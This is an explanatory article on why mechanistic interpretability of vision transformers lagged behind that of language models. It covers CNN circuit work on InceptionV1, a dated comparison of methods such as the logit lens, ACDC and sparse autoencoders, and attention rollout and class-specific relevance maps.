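# Why vision transformer interpretability lagged behind language-model interpretability

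## What was known about the inside of vision models before transformers?

Neural networks that recognise images learn their internal rules from examples. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules by explaining a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their connections. Until about 2020, its most detailed results concerned convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard image models of the 2010s. Transformers, a design from language processing, then began to replace CNNs, and most research into internal mechanisms moved to language models. Comparable work on vision transformers (ViTs) came later. Possible reasons for the delay include researchers' choices, missing tools, the new architecture and the nature of images. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how CNNs and transformers work, and of how well CNNs were already understood.

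### From pixels to a label in a CNN

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the CNN that matters most to this history. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds.

The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 64 filters. Each is a small grid of learned weights, 7 pixels wide, 7 high and three colours deep, 147 in all. The network lays a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and turns any negative sum into zero (a step known as ReLU). Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this. This produces a grid of 112 by 112 cells with 64 numbers in each cell, one per filter.

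Each later layer takes the previous layer's grid as its input. Pooling steps between layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid from 112 cells a side to 56, 28, 14 and then 7. Meanwhile, the number of values per cell grows to 1,024. Most of the layers are in "Inception modules", which apply filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results. At the end, the network averages each of the 1,024 values over the 7-by-7 grid, and a last layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. The network has 22 layers, counting only those with weights.

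This design builds in two assumptions about images. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so the same filter responds to a wheel in the corner of a photograph and a wheel in the middle. Each cell depends only on a neighbourhood of the layer below, so the network combines information from distant parts of the picture only gradually, over successive layers.

### The same picture in a vision transformer

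*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gave up most of this. It applied the transformer already used for language to images, with as few changes as possible. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in language are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector (a list of numbers). The vision transformer (ViT) gets its tokens by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196.

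Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns them into an embedding, a vector of fixed length, which in ViT-Base (the smallest of the paper's three models) is also 768 numbers long. The model places one extra vector alongside these 196 patch tokens, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which corresponds to no part of the picture. These vectors don't record where in the image each patch came from, so the model adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors.

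Twelve layers follow, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes three shorter vectors from every token, called the query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after scaling and a softmax, determines how much of the second token's value flows into the first. Each head produces a 197 by 197 table of weights for each picture, so ViT-Base, with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, produces 144 tables. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units that processes each token separately.

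Neither part overwrites the token's vector. If z is the state of all the tokens on entering a layer, and LN a normalising step, the layer computes

z′ = z + attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

and passes z″ on. Written out over 12 layers, the final state is the original embedding plus 24 updates. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, since every layer reads from it and adds to it. The classifier at the end takes only the CLS vector as its input. Whatever the model has found out about the 196 patches can affect the answer only if some attention head has carried it there.

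The middle layers of InceptionV1 also work on a 14-by-14 grid, so at that stage both models have one vector for each of 196 places. But a cell in the CNN draws on its neighbours, whereas a patch token can draw on any other patch from the first layer onwards. Apart from the division into squares, the ViT has to learn from scratch how places in a picture relate, so it needs more training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size, but matched or beat them after training on 14 to 300 million images.

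### Neurons, features and heat maps

In a CNN, "neuron" usually means one filter and its output across the grid, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 neurons. In a ViT, it usually means one hidden unit of an MLP. A neuron's activation measures how strongly it responds to a given input.

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. More generally, a feature can be a direction in activation space, where each coordinate is the activation of one neuron in a layer and each direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Some neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A circuit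 is a small part of a model's computation that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In the CNN work, a circuit was typically a handful of features and the weights between them.

Attribution maps belong to a different line of research. An attribution map is a heat map of how much each image region contributed to a model's output. For a photograph that a model labels "husky", it might show that the snout contributed more than the snow, but it doesn't explain what the model computed from those regions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, described attribution and feature visualization as the two main threads in the young field and focused on feature visualization.

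### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation adjusts an image to raise the activation of a chosen neuron, keeping fixed the weights that training would adjust. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats.

Optimising an image only to excite a neuron tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but resembles no photograph. *Feature Visualization* reviews the remedies researchers had tried by then. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes the noise, but also some genuine edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that survive such changes. Adding a learned model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear what came from the network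 under study and what came from the added model.

A simpler way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most. But these photographs contain both what activates the neuron and whatever tends to appear alongside it, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. The two methods work best as checks on each other. For one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, a single optimised image suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The researchers then optimised several images at once, using an objective that also rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. The photographs supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close to dog fur.

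Applying the method to each layer gave a picture of the whole network. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post announcing the article, described a progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

### Scoring neurons against a dictionary

A person still has to interpret an optimised image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used a labelled dataset, Broden, to identify what each neuron detects. Broden combined several image collections. Its labels for objects, parts, materials and colours mark individual pixels, while its scene and texture labels cover whole images. For each neuron, the method set a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of its activations across Broden exceeded. It then enlarged the neuron's coarse activation grid to the size of the image and compared the regions above the threshold with those carrying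 a given label, such as "lamp". The score was the area of their overlap divided by the area of their union, with both areas summed over the dataset. A neuron scoring above 0.04 counted as a detector for that concept.

That threshold is low, since an overlap of one twenty-fifth is enough to pass. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the order in which networks ranked. They also asked human raters to judge the labels for neurons in AlexNet, an earlier CNN. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted the automatic labels for 71 per cent of the neurons that people could interpret, and human-written labels for 91 per cent. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The automatic labels did worse there because the method can only find concepts in its dictionary, and Broden had few names for simple colours and textures.

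The most important experiment in *Network Dissection* tested whether individual neurons are more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. Earlier work had found the two equally meaningful, which would make a neuron just one arbitrary direction among many. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a following layer could undo it exactly, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. *Feature Visualization* reports a milder version of this result, in which random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

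So the individual neuron was a privileged unit in these CNNs, and studying a layer neuron by neuron was worthwhile. But even among CNNs, how readable the neurons were depended on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, a routine aid to training, significantly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed about the same. Networks trained on unlabelled images had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

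### The Circuits thread and the curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), all then at OpenAI, went further and set out to interpret the weights. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles, mostly about InceptionV1, that ran into 2021, when several of the authors were turning to language models. It made three claims, which the group called speculative: networks consist of features people can understand, the weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

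A weight between two units can be interpreted only when researchers know what both units respond to. For example, a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector means that wheels count as evidence for cars. The weights of a CNN filter also have a spatial layout, so they show where the wheel has to be.

The thread's most thorough case was a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, one of InceptionV1's early layers. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc matching the curve, and the weights around it are near or below zero. The later neuron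 therefore fires when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve at successive points along the arc. An early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc and inhibits the later neuron. For curve detectors at other angles, the pattern of weights rotates to match.

Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves. Four concern behaviour, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, carried them out at length:

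- Feature visualisation always yielded curves, even with the term that rewards variety.
- Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. His labels lined up well with how strongly one of the neurons, 3b:379, had fired.
- Computer-drawn curves of the right angle and radius drove activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average.
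- When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron in the family faded as the next began to fire.

The other three arguments concern the circuit. First, its inputs make sense, as just described. Second, so do the neurons that use its output, which detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Third, the researchers set the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and obtained working curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the handmade neurons approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. This last argument is probably the hardest of the seven to dismiss, since a mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

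The evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. Strong activations are rare, and when Cammarata and colleagues weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They may be right, as many of the "unrelated" images on closer inspection contained faint curves, but the labels came from one person, who had trouble with afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The drawn curves also exposed a weakness in the neurons, whose activation moved by several standard deviations in response to changes that a person can barely see.

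Besides curves, which anyone might have guessed, the thread found features that nobody had predicted. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In later layers, InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways that inhibit each other, and a layer after that merges them. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), the slides of a talk, reports a test by intervention in which removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

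### One small network, partly understood

This work left vision models better understood than other kinds of model, but the lead was narrow. In the same slides, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80 per cent in the early layers. He added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

InceptionV1 was also small, and old by the standards of the field. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, lists it at 7 million parameters, against 60 million for AlexNet and 138 million for VGG-19, both also CNNs. ViT-Base has 86 million, and its MLPs alone contain nearly 37,000 neurons. Researchers mostly had to hope that findings from one network would carry over to the next. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four CNN architectures,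 but they called their evidence for a wider pattern anecdotal.

The analysis was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family, but its ten neurons took them months. As they pointed out, a glance at the optimised image and the top photographs is usually enough to get the gist of a neuron, but this is much weaker evidence than they assembled for curves. The slides list scaling such analysis to very large models as an open question.

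More labour would not have solved the problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* had already shown one in 2017, neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues re-examined it and found no hidden resemblance between the two, as the optimised images contained whiskers and furry legs for cats and shiny bodywork for cars. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

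One circuit showed how this mixing can arise. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars and little else. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, difficulty telling them apart is an unlikely explanation for the mixing. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as the reason. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, a later layer can still separate the two. Saving neurons this way may help a network that has to distinguish a hundred or so kinds of dog.

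If that is correct, a neuron-by-neuron survey might miss some features entirely, because they exist only as small parts of many neurons. Olah's slides also raise this possibility. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they later recovered some features the survey had missed, including curve detectors that filled gaps in the original family.

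## Did vision work really fall behind, and by how much?

In 2020 the neural network that researchers understood best was an image model. One way to check whether vision then fell behind is to find when researchers first tried each method that became standard for language models on a vision transformer (ViT) or a CLIP-style model. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that matching pictures and captions get similar vectors. The image encoder is a convolutional network in some versions and a ViT in others.

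Seven methods have a reasonably well-known first use on both sides:

| Method | Language models | ViTs or CLIP-style models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens: applies the model's final output layer to its intermediate states | August 2020 | October 2023 | 38 |
| Causal tracing: corrupts the input, then restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer | February 2022 | August 2023 | 18 |
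| Hooked-model library: software for reading and changing any activation while the model runs | 2022 (TransformerLens) | 2023–24 (Prisma) | 12–24 |
| Automated circuit discovery: removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter | April 2023 (ACDC) | April 2026 (Vi-CD) | 36 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE): splits activations into a few features | autumn 2023 | spring 2024 | about 6 |
| Open SAE suite: ready-trained SAEs for many layers, free to download | summer 2024 (Gemma Scope) | April 2025 (Prisma) | about 9 |
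| Cross-layer transcoder: replaces a model's MLPs with sparse features, so that researchers can follow a computation from feature to feature | 2025 | 2026 | about 12 |

Vision work came later every time, by between half a year and a little over three years. But most of these gaps depend on which work counts as the first, and some change a lot when you look at what the researchers did.

### How firm are the dates?

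The logit lens gap is the longest and one of the best supported. nostalgebraist described the method in *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post, after noticing that GPT-2 often reaches a good guess for the next word well before its last layer. Three years later, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) similarly used the ViT's own classifier to read class labels off the image tokens at every layer. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this with ViTs for image classification.

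Both dates could be moved earlier. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed to a paper on BERT, another language model, that had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before. In vision, Ghiasi and colleagues had already found that image tokens in a ViT's last layer contain information about the class, though it was Vilas and colleagues who traced that information through the earlier layers. Neither correction changes the gap much. It is fairer to subtract two months from the gap, because the ViT only appeared in October 2020.

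The 18-month gap for causal tracing understates how far vision lagged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced the method to find where a language model stores facts. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit et al., 2023) adapted it to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and presented the result as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder and an answer decoder. The researchers added noise to the image encoder's output, then restored individual states only in the other two parts, which both process text. On 200 questions about colour, restoring a state made a clear difference only in the last of the question encoder's twelve layers and the last three layers of the decoder.

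That finding concerns where a text module starts to use a picture. It doesn't explain how the image encoder processed the picture beforehand, which is the question that matters for vision transformers. The starting date is also debatable. Palit and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues had applied the same kind of causal analysis to gender bias in GPT-2 in 2020.

### Who first automated the search for circuits?

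ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in April 2023, treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. It removes the edges, or connections between nodes, that hardly affect the output, and the remaining graph is the circuit. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues carried the procedure over to vision transformers as Vi-CD, and claim to have introduced edge-based circuit discovery there "for the first time".

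According to *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), Hamblin and colleagues used pruning to automate the search for circuits in image models in 2022, a year before ACDC. But language-model research also had a precursor in 2021, when Cao, Sanh and Rush trained a mask over a model's components that balanced accuracy against the number of components kept.

The vision study closest to ACDC in time came only eight months after it. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, set out to extend to images what had worked for language, and Rajaram and colleagues had already shown the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, starts from a few example images of a concept. For every neuron m in one layer and every neuron n in the next, it computes a score:

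score(m, n) = |activation of m| × (rate at which n's response changes with m)

A pair of neurons, m and n, scores high only if m is active on these images and n is sensitive to m. The method averages the scores over the images and picks a fixed number of neurons per layer. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, reselecting the neurons with the strongest links to those chosen in adjacent layers, until the selection stops changing.

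The test case was the car circuit in InceptionV1, which Olah's group had pieced together by hand in 2020. Given 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the method recovered all four neurons of the original circuit and found additional car neurons.

A harder test used an artificial dataset, CatFish, in which each image shows two things side by side, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and is labelled with the pair. The researchers retrained InceptionV1 on 20 such pairs, searched for the circuit of a single concept and blocked it. When they blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car next to a loafer, it spread its predictions about evenly over all the labels containing a loafer. Blocking the neurons with the largest weights, the selection method used in the 2020 work, had almost no effect on accuracy. This is some evidence that large weights alone are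 a poor guide to what a network uses, at least in the last three layers of InceptionV1.

The same study also covered CLIP, which can be fooled by a written label stuck onto an object. The researchers collected pictures of red and green traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour pasted on, and CLIP classified 3 per cent of them correctly. After they removed a text-reading circuit that made up 6 per cent of the connections in one layer, it classified 87 per cent correctly. The paper refers to channels and to layers 2, 3 and 4, so this CLIP was probably a convolutional version, and even this may not count as a circuit in a vision transformer.

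This work does not seem to contradict the 2026 claim. Żukowska and colleagues cite it and class it as node-based, which seems fair because the method scores pairs of neurons but returns a list of individual neurons. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) is harder to reconcile with the claim. It extracts concepts at each layer of a vision model and weights the connections between them, which produces a graph with edges in the ordinary sense. However, its nodes are concepts recovered from the activations, whereas the nodes in Vi-CD are the model's own attention heads and MLPs.

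So the claim holds if a circuit has to be the same kind of object that ACDC finds in a language model, and the gap is then three years. If any automatically discovered circuit in an image model counts, the gap is eight months, or vision was slightly ahead of ACDC. The narrow reading is better for measuring how well researchers understand vision transformers in particular. The broad reading shows that some vision researchers were already working on circuits.

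### Did the gap shrink?

Sparse autoencoders spread from language models to vision models much faster. Anthropic and an independent group published their language-model results in autumn 2023. By spring 2024, Hugo Fry (hugofry on LessWrong) had trained one on a CLIP vision transformer using ImageNet photographs and put its features online for anyone to browse.

The idea behind sparse autoencoders had partly travelled the other way, from vision to language models. In the comments under *interpreting GPT*, a reader suggested decomposing GPT's embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its starting vector. One technique the reader named was non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes data as a sum of parts that can't cancel each other out. Clarity, the OpenAI interpretability team behind the Circuits thread on the vision model InceptionV1, usually applied this technique to networks'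 activations to extract interpretable components. A reply objected that decomposing the matrix into strictly perpendicular directions would mislead, because GPT probably uses a far larger set of nearly perpendicular ones, and asked whether there were standard techniques for finding them. Sparse autoencoders became the usual technique three years later, first in language models.

For open suites of SAEs, the gap depends on how large a release has to be to count. Vision followed about nine months after Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models. But open SAEs for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 Small had already appeared on LessWrong on 2 February 2024, which would make the gap fourteen months.

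The gaps seem to be shrinking for methods that appeared more recently in language-model work. The gap was 38 months for a method from 2020, 18 months for one from early 2022, and six to twelve months for those from late 2023 onwards, with ACDC as the exception. Part of this trend is an artefact, because a method from 2025 can't have a three-year gap by 2026, and the list leaves out methods that nobody has yet tried on a vision transformer. SAEs did reach vision transformers quickly, but seven methods are too few to establish a trend.

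Comparing first uses also leaves out how much work followed, and there the difference looks larger. More than fifty later posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forum link to the logit lens post. Judging by their titles, most concern language models, one is about a Go-playing network and none is about a vision transformer. This count is crude, and it exaggerates the difference because readers of these forums care mostly about language models. Still, ACDC had become teaching material by October 2024, eighteen months before Vi-CD appeared. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) took a class through ACDC and a faster successor, a week after discussing three papers that had found circuits by hand.

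### A method that reached vision first

Vision work was ahead in automatically describing neurons. In 2017, Network Dissection matched neurons in CNNs to labels from a fixed dictionary. Two of its researchers, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, also worked on MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2022. MILAN generates a new phrase to describe each neuron.

It starts with the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly. Then it looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with those regions:

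log p(description | regions) − log p(description)

The first term favours phrases that fit the regions. The second penalises phrases that would be likely for any neuron, so "the tops of boats" scores higher than "objects" if both fit. MILAN learned to estimate these probabilities from descriptions people had written for neurons.

Rajaram and colleagues describe one practical use of the descriptions. An earlier defence against misleading text in images used MILAN to identify every unit that appeared to recognise writing, then switched them all off. Their own circuit method partly aimed to do the same while disabling less of the network.

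OpenAI published a similar method for language models in 2023, about a year after MILAN. GPT-4 generated an explanation of a GPT-2 neuron from text excerpts on which the neuron had fired. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and OpenAI scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Nick Cammarata, who helped create the method, had earlier labelled images by hand for the work on curve detectors.

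MILAN's lead fits the history of CNN research, where naming neurons was an established problem with datasets and benchmarks. It also shows that vision could lag in one kind of interpretability without lagging in all of them. But MILAN's lead is in describing single neurons in words, and most of the methods in which vision trailed concern what happens between neurons or layers.

### What researchers said at the time

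Vision researchers said throughout this period that their field was behind. In August 2023 Palit and colleagues wrote that the causal methods developed for language models "remain unusable for multimodal models" without considerable changes for the different architecture. Two months later Vilas and colleagues wrote that vision transformers still needed a mechanistic explanation despite their growing use. A year after the first SAE on CLIP, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) still called comparable advances in vision transformers "limited". In 2026 Żukowska and colleagues found that circuit discovery in vision had largely stayed at the level of neurons, channels and features.

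All four statements come from papers that introduce a method to fill the gap they describe, which is an incentive to make the gap look wide. The statements still deserve some weight because they span nearly three years and are consistent with one another and with the dates.

Meanwhile, interpretability work on language models continued to advance. By 2025 Anthropic was using cross-layer transcoders to trace how one of its commercial models arrived at particular answers. By 2026 ACDC had several faster or more faithful successors, but according to Żukowska and colleagues, all of them had been developed and evaluated only on language models.

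### Behind in what?

Nearly all of these comparisons use methods called "mechanistic interpretability", a term whose meaning is disputed. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argue in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that researchers use "mechanistic" in four ways. The strict technical sense requires a claim about causes inside the model, while the loose one covers any study of a model's internals. In its cultural senses, the word refers either to a particular community, which grew up alongside an older group of researchers studying language-model interpretability, or to the whole field, as a fashionable name. The size of vision's lag depends heavily on which meaning one uses.

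In the strict sense, the 38-month gap drops out of the comparison, because the logit lens shows what can be read from an intermediate state, not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls it fundamentally correlational for this reason. Experiments that intervene on vision transformers predate Vi-CD. Vilas and colleagues mention work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who in 2021 perturbed parts of ViTs to measure how much attention and MLP layers each matter to performance. This evidence is causal, but it concerns whole layers rather than anything as specific as a circuit.

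In the loose sense, vision work was hardly delayed. Raghu and colleagues compared the internal representations of ViTs and CNNs in 2021, within a year of the ViT's publication, and measured how attention and MLP layers contribute to the residual stream. Park and Kim studied the statistical properties of both kinds of layer soon afterwards. Neither paper belonged to the circuits tradition, so a history that covers only work labelled "mechanistic" could easily miss them.

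The lag is longest if "mechanistic" refers to the research community, and in this sense it partly reflects which researchers were talking to each other. The logit lens and the first SAE on a CLIP vision transformer both began as LessWrong posts. Most people who read and wrote such posts studied language models, so years could pass before one of them tried a method on images.

If "interpretability" covers the whole field, it includes attribution maps. Research on these remained large after the move to transformers, and the results are easy to display because the inputs are images. Even Vilas and colleagues, who were mainly interested in the mechanism, also used their method to mark the parts of an image that matter most for a class. By this definition, vision transformers have had interpretability research from the start, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues included pictures of the model's attention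 in the paper that introduced it.

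## What did attention maps reveal about vision transformers, and what did they miss?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues made the attention maps in the original ViT paper with attention rollout, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf noted in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). Abnar and Zuidema had designed the method for language models and published it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), only five months before the ViT paper.

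A simpler way to see what a transformer relied on is to plot the CLS token's attention weights in the last layer. But by that layer, each token also contains information from other patches. If a token began as a patch of grass beside a dog, a high weight on it may be due to the dog. Rollout is meant to trace the weights back to the original patches.

### How attention rollout works

For each layer, the method averages the attention tables of all the heads into one table, W. Row i of W lists how much token i takes from every token, and each row adds up to 1. Let V be the stack of token vectors entering the layer. If the layer did nothing except mix these vectors and add the result to the residual stream, its output would be

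V′ = V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. The rows of W + I add up to 2, so the method halves them:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices, from the last layer L back to the first, gives the rollout:

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The CLS row of R gives the share of the final CLS token that the method attributes to each input. Information can reach the CLS token by many routes through the layers. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results.

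Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: CLS, a dog patch and a grass patch. In the second layer, one head gives the CLS row as (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the other gives (0, 1, 0), which average to (0.2, 0.8, 0). Here are that row and the first layer's averages, before and after mixing with the identity matrix:

| Receiving token | From CLS | From dog | From grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
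| Layer 1, dog | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| Layer 1, grass | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |

Judging by the last layer alone, the grass contributed nothing. Rollout multiplies the mixed CLS row of layer 2 by the mixed matrix of layer 1:

CLS: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.48

Dog: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.30

Grass: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.22

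Most of the grass's share, 0.16 of the 0.22, came through the dog token, which had attended heavily to the grass in the first layer. For a real ViT, the 196 patch values go back into their 14-by-14 grid, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph to make the heat map.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They ranked the words in each sentence by how much blanking out each one changed the probability of the right answer, then compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. But rollout hardly helped on a pretrained model that judges sentiment, where the correlations with a gradient-based ranking were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

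Attention rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, it splits credit equally between attention and the residual stream, so attention gets credit for half of each token's new state even if the attention heads barely changed it. Partly for this reason, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result only as a summary of how information could spread through attention, not as a record of how the token vectors evolved.

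### Making the map depend on the class

Rollout also gives the same map for every label, because its formula doesn't refer to labels. If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog". Chefer and colleagues set out to fix this.

Their method starts at the output, where it gives the class of interest, say "dog", a relevance of 1 and every other class 0. It then passes this relevance backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to how much each contributed. Two parts of a transformer cause problems. At a residual connection, large numbers of opposite sign can nearly cancel. If 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, their shares of a relevance of 1 are 1,000 and −999, and the values become extremely large as this repeats over many layers. Where attention multiplies one computed matrix by another,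 the total relevance changes, although it should stay the same throughout the network. The method therefore rescales the relevance at both places.

This gives every attention weight a relevance, R. The method also computes the weight's gradient, ∇A, which is the rate at which the "dog" score would change if the weight changed. For each layer it then forms

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

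where the multiplication is entry by entry and the ⁺ turns negative values into zero. Multiplying these matrices across layers, as in rollout, gives the map. The difference is that rollout averages the attention weights themselves, while this method averages a quantity that depends on the class.

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-Base in two ways. The first test gradually masked the pixels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first, and more slowly when the least relevant are masked first. The second test used 4,276 images with outlined objects and scored each map by its overlap with the outlined object, divided by their combined area.

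| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Match with object outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The researchers adapted Grad-CAM, a class-specific method for CNNs, to the ViT's last attention layer. Their own method ranked first in every test, though it beat rollout by only one to three points in the masking tests. When they used only the last layer, without multiplying across layers, the outline score fell only to 59.9, so most of the gain came from combining relevance with gradients.

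The masking test is more informative than comparing a map with an object's outline, because it changes the input and checks how the classifier's answer changes. Matching the outline shows little about what the classifier used, since it may have recognised a husky by the snow. Chefer and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had settled whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decided the label.

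Rollout was still used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers it for ViTs because it stays close to how the model routes information, but notes that it isn't class-specific.

### Outlines without labels

The most striking attention maps came from a model trained without labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a training method that gives two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, different crops of the same photograph. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from producing the same output for every picture.

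In the last layer of a DINO-trained ViT, the CLS token's attention falls on the main objects in a picture and follows their edges, even though nothing in the training procedure specifies objects. Different heads attend to different objects or parts, including ones that are small or partly hidden.

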